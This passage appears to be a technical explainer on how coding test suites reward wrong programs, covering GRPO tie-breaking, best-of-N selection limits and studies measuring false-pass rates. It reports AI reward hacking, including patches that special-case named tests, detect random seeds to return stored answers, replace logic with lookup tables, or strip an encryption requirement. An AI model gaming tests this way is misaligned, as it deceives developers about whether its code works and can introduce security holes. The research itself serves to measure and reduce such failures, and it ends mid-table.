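Under the plain gradient, the probability of the correct program rises at first, then falls below its starting value by the time the pass rate reaches 99%. The equation doesn't inherently favour wrong code, though. If the correct program had started at 30% and the wrong one at 10%, the correct one would have reached 95%.

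In this model, the advantage goes to the most likely program text, even when a different behavior is more likely overall. Suppose the language model can write the correct program in three different ways, each with probability 0.10, and writes one wrong program with probability 0.20. Correct code starts out more likely overall, at 0.30 to 0.20, but the wrong program is more likely than any single correct version, so it gains on all three.

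The result also depends on the update rule. The natural gradient measures step size by how much the probabilities change, instead of how much the z's change. In this model it removes the factor p(y), so z(y) changes at the rate R(y) − J, and the log-ratio of two programs' probabilities changes at the rate R(a) − R(b). That rate is zero for tied programs, so their ratio stays constant. Sinha and colleagues say in their abstract that the collapse is independent of the optimisation algorithm, but their theorem covers plain gradient ascent on a softmax, and the natural gradient optimises the same objective without widening the gap between tied programs' probabilities.

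Their experiments do show the effect in GRPO. On a grid where four separate regions had the same high reward, GRPO concentrated most of its probability on one of them, even with a bonus for randomness. Their remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that at equilibrium each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. On the same grid, it recovered all four regions. Applied to the four last-digit programs, it would push each one's probability toward a quarter, which preserves variety among the passing programs but does not favor the only correct one.

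In practice, GRPO differs from the equation in two ways. It divides by the standard deviation, which speeds up or slows down all the changes for a task together, at least in large groups. Small groups also add randomness. A program with a probability of 1% is missing from 92% of groups of eight, and its reward has no effect on those updates. Even two tied programs with equal probabilities can drift apart because one happens to appear more often, and the feedback then widens the gap.

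### What shared parameters change

A language model doesn't store a separate number for each program. It writes programs piece by piece, using the same parameters for all of them, so an update that makes one program more likely also moves others. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe this with a coupling between pairs of outputs. Let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of output *i* with respect to the parameters, and let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of Uᵢ and Uⱼ. A small update on output *j*, with learning rate η and advantage Aⱼ, then changes the log-probability of output *i* by about

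η Aⱼ Kᵢⱼ.

Adding these effects over a sampled group, the log-ratio of two tied programs *a* and *b* changes by about

η Σⱼ Aⱼ (Kₐⱼ − K_bⱼ).

With shared parameters, the change in a program's probability depends on the rewards of every program in the group, including its own. If a wrong program that passes the tests shares most of its code with programs that fail, the updates that make the failing programs less likely may make it less likely too. The same can happen to a correct program that closely resembles programs that narrowly fail. Shared parameters can therefore favor either the correct or the wrong program when their rewards are tied, and the simple equation for separate programs doesn't determine which.

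Huang and colleagues measured the coupling among one seven-billion-parameter model's correct answers to mathematics problems. Coupling was much more positive between answers that used the same method than between answers that used different methods, where it was weak or negative. They did not measure code, but if it behaves similarly, rewarding one program that misses a case would also make the model more likely to write other programs built the same way.

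They also prove that, under assumptions about factors such as the learning rate and answer length, GRPO and two of its variants concentrate probability on a single strategy for each problem. In their experiments on two model families, accuracy eventually fell abruptly under all five standard training recipes, including one with a KL penalty. They explain the penalty's failure by showing that it can't preserve several strategies when the best one's reward exceeds the next best by enough relative to β. Exactly tied programs have no such gap, so that argument doesn't cover them. The concentration result implies that one strategy will dominate, but whether that strategy is correct depends on how the tie is broken.

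### Small pressures that break ties

Developers often add other terms to the reward, such as a penalty for long answers. Tied programs earn the same reward for passing tests, so any difference in their total reward comes from these other terms.

In the last-digit task, the right program `abs(n) % 10` is longer than the wrong program `n % 10`. Suppose a length penalty takes 0.05 off the longer one's reward, with β = 0.2 as before. At the KL optimum, the ratio of wrong to right is multiplied by

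exp(0.05 / 0.2) = exp(0.25) ≈ 1.28.

With the starting probabilities used above, the ratio rises from 3 to 3.85. The share of right programs falls from 25% to about 20%, while the pass rate stays at 99%. The penalty's effect depends on its size relative to β, not relative to the reward of 1 for passing. If β were 0.05, the same penalty would multiply the ratio by 2.7. If β were 0.01, it would multiply the ratio by 148 and leave right programs with about 0.2% of the total.

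Length pressure could just as well help. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) reports that correct samples were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload it examined. But the incorrect samples include those that any reasonable check would reject, so the comparison doesn't show whether correct programs tend to be shorter than wrong ones that pass, and a wrong program can be short because it leaves out a case.

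### Partial credit and its ties

The pass-rate reward separates many programs that the binary reward ties at zero, but it still ties those that pass the same number of tests. A suite of ten tests has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of passes and failures but only eleven possible pass rates, and 252 of those patterns give a pass rate of one half. A nearly finished program and a crude shortcut can share that score even though they pass entirely different tests.

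Suppose a group of eight programs contains one that takes a shortcut and one that needs one more repair. Both score 0.5, and the other six score 0.2. The binary reward would give all eight zero, so there would be no update. The pass-rate reward gives the two higher-scoring programs an advantage of +1.73 each, so training encourages the shortcut as strongly as the nearly correct program.

The pass-rate reward also weakens the preference for passing every test. At the KL optimum with β = 0.2, the binary reward multiplies the odds of a fully passing program against any failing one by 148. The pass-rate reward multiplies them by only exp(0.1/0.2) ≈ 1.65 if the failing program passes nine tests out of ten. If that failing program starts out twice as likely as the fully passing one, it is still more likely at the optimum.

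Li and colleagues examined how these scores affect training. They chose 392 tasks for which none of a model's sampled programs passed every test but a stronger model could supply one that did. After a single small update using the pass-rate advantages, the probability of the passing program barely changed. When they added a rewritten version of that program to the group of sampled programs, its probability clearly rose.

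Updates from individual programs pushed the model in opposite directions. Li and colleagues had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 label each failed program as helpful if it was close enough to the reference to repair with a small change, or harmful if it used a different algorithm, a shortcut or an inefficient method. In 116 of the 318 tasks with both kinds, a harmful program scored higher than every helpful one. In 225 of the 392 tasks, at least one harmful program had a positive advantage while at least one helpful program had a negative one.

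In one of their examples, the task is to replace each entry of a matrix with the product of all the other entries, modulo 12,345. A brute-force program multiplied all the entries into one enormous number, divided it by each entry, and passed 84% of the tests before running out of time. It earned a higher reward than a program that was closer to a proper solution but had a logical error. Labels from a language model can also be wrong, but the probe updates don't depend on them and support the same conclusion.

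This helps explain why the two rewards led to such similar results in their training runs. Under GRPO, the pass-rate reward gave faster progress early on, but the advantage faded. By the end, for 97% of 3,521 training tasks, either both versions of the main model could solve the task or neither could. Using the pass rate for the first third of training and the binary reward for the rest brought no clear gain either. With RLOO, a single sampled program passed 41.0% of the time after training on the binary reward and 40.8% after training on the pass rate.

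### Choosing among samples without training

A developer can also use tests without changing the model at all, by asking for many programs and keeping one that passes. Let *c* be the chance that a sample is right and passes, and *f* the chance that it is wrong and passes. If the developer draws samples until one passes, it comes on the *k*-th draw and is right with probability (1 − c − f)ᵏ⁻¹ c. Summing over all *k* gives

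c / (c + f).

With a limit of *N* samples, the chance of getting a right program is this ratio multiplied by the chance that at least one sample passes, which is 1 − (1 − c − f)ᴺ. For the starting model above, *c* is 0.10 and *f* is 0.30.

| Samples drawn | At least one is right | The chosen program is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 65% | 24.8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 25% |

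A hundred samples almost certainly include a correct program, but the tests can't distinguish it from the incorrect ones that pass. Selection has the same 25% ceiling that KL-penalised training approached as β fell, because both remove failing programs without changing the ratio of correct to incorrect programs among those that pass.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024; first released as "Inference Scaling fLaws") gave the first systematic account of this ceiling for language models. Earlier work had shown that the chance of getting at least one right answer keeps rising over a huge range of sample counts, which raised hopes that a weak model could match a strong one by trying often enough. Stroebl and colleagues tested that idea on MBPP and on HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python problems. They selected programs using the original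 tests, then used the much larger EvalPlus suites to check whether the selected programs were right.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger models. For many of the weaker models, no number of extra samples would have raised accuracy to what GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, achieved on a single attempt. Stroebl and colleagues treat a program that passes the larger suite as correct, and they removed tasks on which the two suites clearly conflicted. They acknowledge that some remaining tasks are unclear about unusual inputs, so some programs they count as wrong may be ambiguous cases.

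They then penalized wrong programs. A right program earned 1, a wrong one that passed the tests lost a fixed amount, and finding no passing program earned 0. When the penalty was four times the reward for a right program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. With lower penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference.

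It can be best to limit the number of attempts, because a long run of failures suggests that the task is hard, and a program that then passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model of easy and hard tasks, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In the model, 58% of tasks are easy, and a sample is right 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. Tests accept every right program and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that a program accepted on the first attempt is wrong about 16% of the time. If the first attempt fails, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and a program accepted on the second attempt is wrong 42% of the time. On the third attempt, the figure is 58%.

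As late as October 2025, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) described imperfect verifiers as largely absent from the analysis of sampling methods. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, has since proved the formula with a limit of *N* and extended it to several models and to tasks of varying difficulty. With a simulated verifier, a curve fitted to the first 32 samples per task kept predicting growth, so its predictions of success at larger sample counts, up to 8,192, were off by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the formula. Further samples can't improve on the first one accepted, so stopping there gave about the same success on competition problems while spending 5% to 25% less.

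Iyengar also found that the wrong programs of stronger models pass the original HumanEval tests more often, from 1.5% of wrong programs for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, which concerns the share of passing programs that are wrong, not the share of wrong programs that pass. Stronger models make mistakes that are harder for tests to catch, but they make far fewer of them. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, then 3.1% of all its samples are wrong programs that pass, and about 97% of its passing programs are right. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, only about 88% of its passing programs are right.

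Choosing the sample with the highest pass rate doesn't raise the ceiling. Iyengar shows that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring answer approaches the share of top-scoring answers that are correct. For a test suite, the top-scoring programs are those that pass every test, so the share is again c/(c + f).

A majority vote can do worse than picking a passing program at random. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains that voting succeeds in the long run only if the model's most common answer is correct. If all the right programs in the example behave one way and all the wrong programs that pass behave another, a vote among the passing programs favours the wrong behaviour by three to one. Taking more samples then moves the chance of choosing a right program towards zero, compared with 25% for a random pick.

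Choosing the correct program from a tied group takes information that the test results don't contain, some of which may come from the code itself. Stroebl and colleagues asked models to follow rules on naming, line length and comments, and found that incorrect programs that passed the tests broke those rules more often than correct ones. Preferring programs that followed the rules would therefore have done somewhat better than chance in their experiment.

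New tests help if they include an input on which the candidates' outputs differ. In one example from *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), the task was to remove neighbouring pairs from a list for the highest total score, and a generated input exposed a wrong program that had passed the benchmark's whole suite. Tests from a source that shares the program's mistake help much less. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks built on a false premise, with 64 candidate programs per task and tests written by a model. Adding more tests reduced wrong selections only modestly, because the model wrote them under the same false premise.

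## How often real test suites accept wrong programs

The share of passing programs that are correct limits how much a developer can gain by using a test suite to select programs. To measure that share, researchers need a stricter check than the suite. They have used larger suites, agreement among independent solutions, comparison with a reference solution, and the tests and judgement of a project's maintainers. They report error rates from under 1% to over 50%. Some of this variation comes from differences between the suites, but much of it comes from which programs the researchers examined and what they counted as wrong.

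### Adding inputs to HumanEval

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced EvalPlus in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. Zhang and Stroebl and colleagues later used its larger test suites as their check. For each of the 164 tasks in HumanEval, Liu, Xia and colleagues showed ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests and asked it for difficult inputs, which gave about 30 per task. A program then made more inputs by changing these seeds according to their data type. It added 1 to a number or subtracted 1, removed or repeated an item in a list, or altered part of a string. Valid results went back into the pool for further changes. Small changes to a positive number mostly give other positive numbers, so the variety of the inputs depends heavily on the seeds.

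Liu and colleagues wrote preconditions for 83 of the tasks as assertions, such as `assert n > 0`, and discarded inputs that violated them. They took the expected outputs from the reference solution, and a program failed if any of its outputs differed. The average suite grew from 9.6 tests to 764.1.

One task asks for the common elements of two lists in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, which doesn't preserve order. The original tests had answers such as [2, 3], which Python happened to return in the right order. A new test with [6, 8, 1] as both lists exposed the mistake.

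GPT-4, writing one program per task, passed the original suites on 88.4% of tasks and the larger suites on 76.2%. That is a fall from 145 tasks to 125, so about 14% of the programs that passed the original suites failed the larger ones. Among the 26 models tested this way, the largest relative fall was 23.1%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original suites beat it on the larger ones.

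The choice of tests mattered more than their number. When Liu and colleagues kept just enough tests to run the same branches of the code, about 11 per task, GPT-4 still scored 86.0%. When they instead chose tests that caught wrong programs written by other models, about 14 per task, it scored 78.7%, close to its result with all 764.

The work also found faults in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's reference solutions. One, a date checker, combined "and" and "or" without the necessary brackets, so it rejected 31 December 1999. None of the original tests revealed this. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them, but the tests added in EvalPlus can still be wrong, as the balanced-brackets and `square_Sum` tasks showed for MBPP.

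These figures are out of date. Much stronger models have replaced the ones Liu and colleagues tested, and AI developers increasingly train and compare models on changes to whole software projects, using test suites that the projects' own programmers wrote.

### Accepted answers on a contest site

AtCoder is a programming contest site with hidden test suites. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) examined 20,375 programs that people had submitted to 106 AtCoder problems and the official suites had accepted. They gave a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, each problem statement and one accepted solution, but not the official tests or the programs being audited. The agent wrote up to 50 test inputs per problem. The expected output for each input was the output that eight accepted solutions agreed on.

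The researchers used slow but simple brute-force solutions to settle disagreements, and a separate program, written from the problem statement, to confirm that each input was legal. The agent's tests repeatably flagged 729 accepted submissions. A wider vote among accepted submissions favored 125 of these over the eight references, 123 of them on a single problem. Another 15 differed only by rounding, which left 589 faulty submissions, 2.9% of those audited, across 74 of the 106 problems. Most gave wrong answers, and 44 crashed.

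Tests from four more agents raised the total to 906, or 4.4%. The legality check removed 1,094 submissions that had failed only on inputs the problem statements ruled out. People then reviewed 203 of the findings and overturned none.

This rate is low partly because the official suites are good. When Xie and colleagues reran them on a separate collection of submissions that AtCoder had rejected, they caught 93.6% of the logic errors, slightly more than any of the agents' suites. The programs also came from people trying to solve the problem for any legal input, so the rate is little evidence of how often tests would accept wrong programs from a model that has had thousands of attempts at passing them.

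### Searching for a wrong patch that passes

An auditor can search for a wrong program that passes the tests instead of examining existing programs. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that professional developers had screened. Rajan gave a model the problem report (the issue), the tests its patches had to pass and the first 30 lines of the reference patch, then asked it to propose up to three patches that passed without solving the issue.

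Some of the patches that passed the tests were correct, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the reference, first by its text and then by its behaviour. To compare behaviour, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marked which of them were stated in the issue. A task counted as hackable if at least one passing patch gave a different result from the reference on any of these inputs.

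With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the patches, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. In total, 35 tasks were hackable in at least one run, so more searching would probably have found more. The tests were the same throughout, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests.

Some of the patches were plainly wrong. One checked which function had called it and applied the special behaviour only inside two named tests. Another was supposed to return the contents of a block of memory but returned the string "memoryview", which the test expected.

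Other passing patches are harder to call wrong. In one task from Django, a framework for building websites, the issue concerns a function that should return nothing when given an empty list of fields. The reference solution does this for any empty collection. One passing patch does it only for an empty list, but that is what the issue literally asks for. As in the earlier sorting example, differing from the reference is a fault only if the task required the reference's behavior.

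A stricter count, which includes only differences on inputs stated in the issue, gives 8.2% of tasks for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. A person also read the 20 passing Sonnet 4 patches that weren't copies of the reference, and by their labels 16.3% of tasks had a genuine hack. Nobody read the Sonnet 5.5 patches this way.

The paper's first version, from June 2026, gave a higher figure for Sonnet 4, 28.6%, than the November version does. It counted 14 tasks as hackable, but three of them had passed only with the reference fix itself. Rajan found that this mistake is easy to make. When the prompt to Sonnet 5.5 left out the excerpt from the reference, 28 of the model's 91 passing patches matched the reference, even though the model had presented them as exploits. The hackable share also fell to 32.0%, or 10.2% on inputs stated in the issue. Those lower figures are more relevant to training,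 because a model in training doesn't see the reference.

The sample was small and not random. Its 49 tasks were taken from the start of the dataset, and all came from two of the twelve projects. Even in a random sample, 11 out of 49 would give a 95% interval of about 13% to 36%.

Rajan later ran Sonnet 5.5 on several newer benchmarks, giving it one attempt per task with the tests hidden and one with them visible. A patch counted only if it failed an extra test that the reference passed. The model produced such patches for 23 of 100 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, although engineers had just spent 404 hours repairing that benchmark. One patch replaced a program for rewriting queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests, the same trick as the last-digit lookup table. The model also produced such patches for 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, whose tasks and tests were written from scratch, and for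 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

A task that can reward a wrong patch may not do so often. Rajan checked 134 sets of published SWE-bench results, comparing tasks of similar human-rated difficulty. Models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than the others. Most of the gap arose because the hackable tasks were ones that models could pass at all. After matching for that and combining three runs of the search, Rajan still found a modest association between hackability and higher scores.

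### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan examined how often wrong patches earn a reward, using training data from SWE-smith. SWE-smith is a collection of tasks made by putting bugs into working software, so the reference fix reverses the bug. Its developers fine-tuned a model called SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 trajectories, the records of an agent's work on a task. They had kept each trajectory because its patch passed the tests.

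Rajan excluded patches identical to the reference, then took one of the remaining trajectories for each task across 12 software projects. The behaviour checks gave a result for 873 of these trajectories.

| Result | Patches | Share of 873 |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| Differs on an input the issue describes | 169 | 19.4% |
| Judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

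Claude Opus 5.5 made the judgements in the last row based on the issue, both patches and the results of running them. It judged 91 of the 169 differences harmless (for example, a change in the order or formatting of results) and left 18 undecided. In 15 of the harmless cases, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference patch did, so treating every difference as an error would have penalized the better patch.

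A second model agreed that 56 of the 60 fixes the first had judged wrong were wrong, and it judged 32 others wrong too. The rate is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either one is enough. A third review of 40 cases largely matched the first two. All the reviewers were models from the same family, and no person labelled any of the cases, so the reviewers' agreement doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

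One of the wrong fixes removed a security endpoint's requirement for an encrypted connection. Another detected the test's random-number seeds and returned precomputed answers from a table. The developers had trained their model on such patches as examples of good work.

The same procedure gave somewhat lower rates for two other sets of training data. In R2E-Gym, 16.7% of 485 patches differed on a described input, and the first reviewer judged 5.4% to be wrong. In Open-SWE-Traces, a later collection from NVIDIA, the reviewers confirmed 9 wrong fixes among 384, or 2.3%. Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests had nothing to do with the issue, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn full reward.

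### Holding agents to the task description

*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 attempts by coding agents that had passed the tests of five benchmarks. For each attempt, a model broke the task description into requirements, looked for ones the patch might have missed, and wrote tests for them. A test could count against an attempt only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and the attempt failed it. A second model then checked, without relying on the reference solution, whether the description required the tested behaviour.

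Using the description and the reference together addresses two weaknesses of simpler methods. A test written from the description alone may have the wrong expected answer, and checking it against the reference can expose the error. A test taken from the reference alone may require an incidental choice made in the reference, and checking it against the description can catch this. But the second check depends on a model's reading of the description, and descriptions are often unclear.

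The procedure refuted 1,545 of the trials that had passed the original tests, or 34.4%. Across all 8,862 trials, including those that had failed the original tests, the share counted as successful fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing trials | Refuted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 61 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 10 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 219 | 29.2% |
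| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 15 | 53.6% |

In one DeepSWE task, the tests checked that a compressed snapshot was shorter than another but never decompressed it. An agent cut off the end of the data, which made it shorter but unreadable. DeepSWE and SWE-Marathon had the highest rates, although their developers wrote the tests to avoid the weaknesses of tests inherited from existing projects. The SWE-Marathon figure is based on only two tasks.

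The result depends on the audit procedure. Yao and colleagues also built a reduced version that audits a few trials per task and then runs the resulting tests on the rest, without judging each new failure. On the three benchmarks where they tried both versions, the reduced version refuted 63.6% of passing trials and the full one 43.2%. The full audit supported only about half of the reduced version's refutations. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear descriptions.

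Rajan reached a much lower figure for DeepSWE. Of 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, 542, or 40%, differed from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models both classified 47 of these as wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12, or 0.9% of all the passing patches. The two studies used different trials and Rajan checked only 103 of the benchmark's tasks, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, 40% is close to the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues refuted, which suggests that much of the gap comes from how each study decided which differences were errors. Rajan describes 0.9% as a lower bound. The true rate for DeepSWE could be far from either study's figure, and having people label a sample of the disputed patches would help to settle it.

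### What maintainers would accept

A software project's maintainers decide which changes to accept, and they consider more than the tests. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), by the AI evaluation research organisation METR, reports how far maintainers' decisions depart from test results. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and several generations of models have followed it.

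The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know which patches came from people and which came from models, and they approved only 68% of the human ones. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with their own earlier decisions. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%.

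After this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below test scores, compared with 34.9 points without it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and gained approval on about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The gap ranged by project from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest.

Not all of these rejections concern wrong programs. The maintainers gave three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the problem, it broke other code, or its code quality was poor. A verbose patch that ignores the project's conventions can still behave as intended. METR's figure therefore covers patches that pass the tests but aren't useful to the project, a larger group than those that pass but behave incorrectly.

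The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the models. Each had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after getting comments. METR says the result doesn't show that the models can't write acceptable patches. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which made approval easier than usual.

### Security patches that only stop the crash

The main test for a security patch is often a single input that makes the program crash, known as a proof of concept. The patch passes if that input no longer causes the crash. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a benchmark that supplies one such input per task. The paper cautions that the agent may have memorized the published fixes, and that a patch can stop the one crash without repairing the fault behind it.

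Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, added a stricter check for 112 historical bugs in 84 open-source projects. Maintainers often write new tests when they fix a bug, and Le and colleagues collected these tests and hid them from the agents. They checked that each patched program built, that the crashing input did no harm in ten runs, and that the program passed the project's existing tests and then the maintainers' new ones.

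One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a sequence of values. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because PHP wrongly treated its arguments as text. The maintainers corrected how the function identifies its arguments. Another plausible patch raises an error whenever either argument isn't text. Both patches stop the crash and pass the existing tests. But the second patch also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP is meant to accept by converting the '0' to a number, and it fails only the new test that the maintainers wrote.

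Le and colleagues tried three generations of Claude models. The newest, Claude Opus 4.7, stopped the crash for about 90% of the bugs, but its patches passed the maintainers' tests for only about 61%, according to *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, a Help Net Security news report on the study. So about a third of the patches that stopped the crash failed those tests. Le and colleagues argue that such a patch can be worse than no patch, because it hides the fault and gives false assurance.

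But a patch that fails the maintainers' tests isn't always wrong. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that these tests can also encode a particular strategy for the fix, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* warns that tests written for one specific change can be too strict. In one case from Le and colleagues, a correct patch failed because the agent had added its own test to the same file as the maintainers' test, which prevented the maintainers' test from being installed. Some of the 39% of bugs without a fully passing patch in their study may therefore have had correct patches that the tests misjudged.

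### Why the rates can't be averaged

| Study | Examined | Counted as wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4's passing programs for 145 HumanEval tasks | Failed a larger suite | 14% |
| Xie and colleagues | 20,375 accepted contest submissions by people | Failed on a legal input | 2.9% with one agent, 4.4% with five |
| Rajan, search | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | A passing patch exists that differs from the reference | 22.4% or 57.8% of tasks, depending on the model |
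| Rajan, training data | 873 passing patches that weren't copies of the reference | Differed on a described input; judged wrong by a model | 19.4%; 6.9% |
| Yao and colleagues | 4,487 passing trials by agents | Failed a test of a requirement in the description | 34.4% |
| METR | 296 AI patches for three projects | Maintainers wouldn't accept the patch | 24-point gap, after adjustment |
| Le and colleagues | Patches for 112 security bugs | Stopped the crash but failed the maintainers' tests | About a third of crash-stopping patches |

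Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they are shares of different things. In the AtCoder audit, the official suites accepted at least one faulty program for 74 of 106 problems (70%), but only 2.9% of the accepted programs were faulty. Both figures come from the same 589 submissions. Rajan's 22.4% and 57.8% are shares of tasks, like the 70%, and converting them into shares of passing programs would require knowing how often a model writes wrong patches without being asked to.

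The programs also came from different sources. Contest entrants and coding agents were trying to solve the task, while Rajan's searching model was told to pass the tests without solving it. Even within one study, the overall rate depends on how many trials come from each benchmark. DeepSWE supplied 63% of the trials that Yao and colleagues audited and 80% of those they refuted. Weighting all five benchmarks equally would lower their rate from 34.4% to 30.4%.

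The measurement errors would not cancel out either. A search or a new set of tests misses some faults, which makes the measured rate of accepted wrong programs too low. Comparing programs with a reference counts acceptable alternatives as errors, which makes the rate too high. METR's maintainers also rejected code for reasons that no test of behaviour would detect.

To find the rate for a particular training run, a developer would have to sample that run's passing programs and check them against the task descriptions, with people deciding disputed cases. Rajan's audit of training data comes closest to this, but it relied on models for the final judgement and covered patches a developer had already selected for training.

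## What happens to models trained on tests that accept wrong programs

When tests accept a wrong program during training, the model earns a reward for writing it. This could teach the model to write worse code in general, or leave it making the same mistakes as before. Rajan's audits counted wrong programs that pass the tests but didn't involve training models. As a next step, Rajan suggested comparing training on faulty tasks with training on repaired versions, using the same amount of computing for each. Zhang ran this kind of comparison on the MBPP tasks in July 2026.

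### The same tasks with two sets of tests

Zhang trained pairs of models that differed only in the tests that decided the reward. Both models in a pair had the same starting model, 250 MBPP training tasks, settings and random seeds. The leaky arm was rewarded for passing a task's original tests, about three per task. The hardened arm was rewarded for passing the tests that EvalPlus added, about 105 per task on average. The hardened arm didn't use the original tests, and for 313 of the 378 tasks in the study the two sets have no test in common.

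Each run used GRPO with groups of eight programs and lasted 400 steps. Zhang ran five seeds per arm on the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama-3.2-1B. For the final comparison, Zhang used EvalPlus's added tests to score programs from every arm on 128 MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks, none of which the models had trained on.

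Zhang also measured each task's leakiness before training, which is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the added ones. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran both sets of tests on all of them. If 10 of the 16 pass the original tests and 4 of those 10 fail the added ones, the leakiness is 0.4.

Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main questions and the criteria for answering them before the data existed. The paper labels the answers to those questions confirmatory and all other results exploratory. Exploratory results are weaker evidence, because someone who tries many analyses after seeing the data will find some patterns by chance.

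### A higher reward for about the same ability

The main confirmatory comparison found little measurable harm from the weaker tests. After 400 steps, the Qwen model trained on the hardened tests had a pass rate on held-out tasks 0.20 percentage points higher than the one trained on the weaker tests. Zhang had decided in advance to treat a loss below 1.5 points as small, and the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points. With five seeds, the experiment couldn't reliably detect a true gap between 0.2 and 1.5 points, so it rules out a large loss but not a small one.

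The training also achieved little. Both arms gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval, or about two points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would therefore be more than a third of the improvement. The experiment would have been more informative if the models had improved more, because poor rewards could then have reduced the improvement by a larger amount.

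The difference between the arms looked very different in the training reward than on the held-out tests. The leaky arm's average training reward was 8.37 points higher than the hardened arm's, so a developer comparing them by reward alone would have chosen the leaky arm. Yet even on the training tasks, 50.0% of the leaky arm's programs passed both sets of tests, while 50.4% of the hardened arm's passed the added set.

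The difference came from programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones. These are only suspected false positives, because the added tests also contain mistakes, as in the balanced-brackets and `square_Sum` tasks. Zhang puts them at 8.82% of the leaky arm's rewarded programs, but other figures in the paper imply a larger share. The average share per quarter of the run went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and about 18% of the leaky arm's programs that passed the original tests failed the added ones.

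Leakiness measured before training was a good predictor of which tasks would produce these programs. Its rank correlation with the share of suspects among a task's rewarded programs was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two put the tasks in exactly the same order, and adjusting for task difficulty barely changed it. On the 77 training tasks with some measured leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded programs were suspects, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Both results are confirmatory. They are useful to developers because sampling 16 programs per task to measure leakiness takes far less compute than a training run. Most of the suspects came from a few tasks, and repairing the tests of the worst 18 would have removed about half of them.

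To find out how many suspects were really wrong, Zhang first planned to judge a sample by hand, but this failed twice. In the first sample, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on faults in the tests, and in the second, the evidence contradicted the label for 6 of 20 programs labelled as wrong. Zhang then wrote rules for each kind of test fault, approved them task by task, and applied them to all 2,821 suspects from the Qwen model. As the rules excused more programs, the share judged wrong fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and finally to 47.57%. The 95% interval is wide (36.4% to 60.5%) because the suspects cluster in a few tasks. Treating nearly every failure on the added tests as an error would have doubled the count of wrong programs.

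Roughly 4% to 8% of the leaky arm's rewards went to programs that the audit found to be wrong, depending on which figure for the suspects is right. The table compares the three models.

| | Status | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
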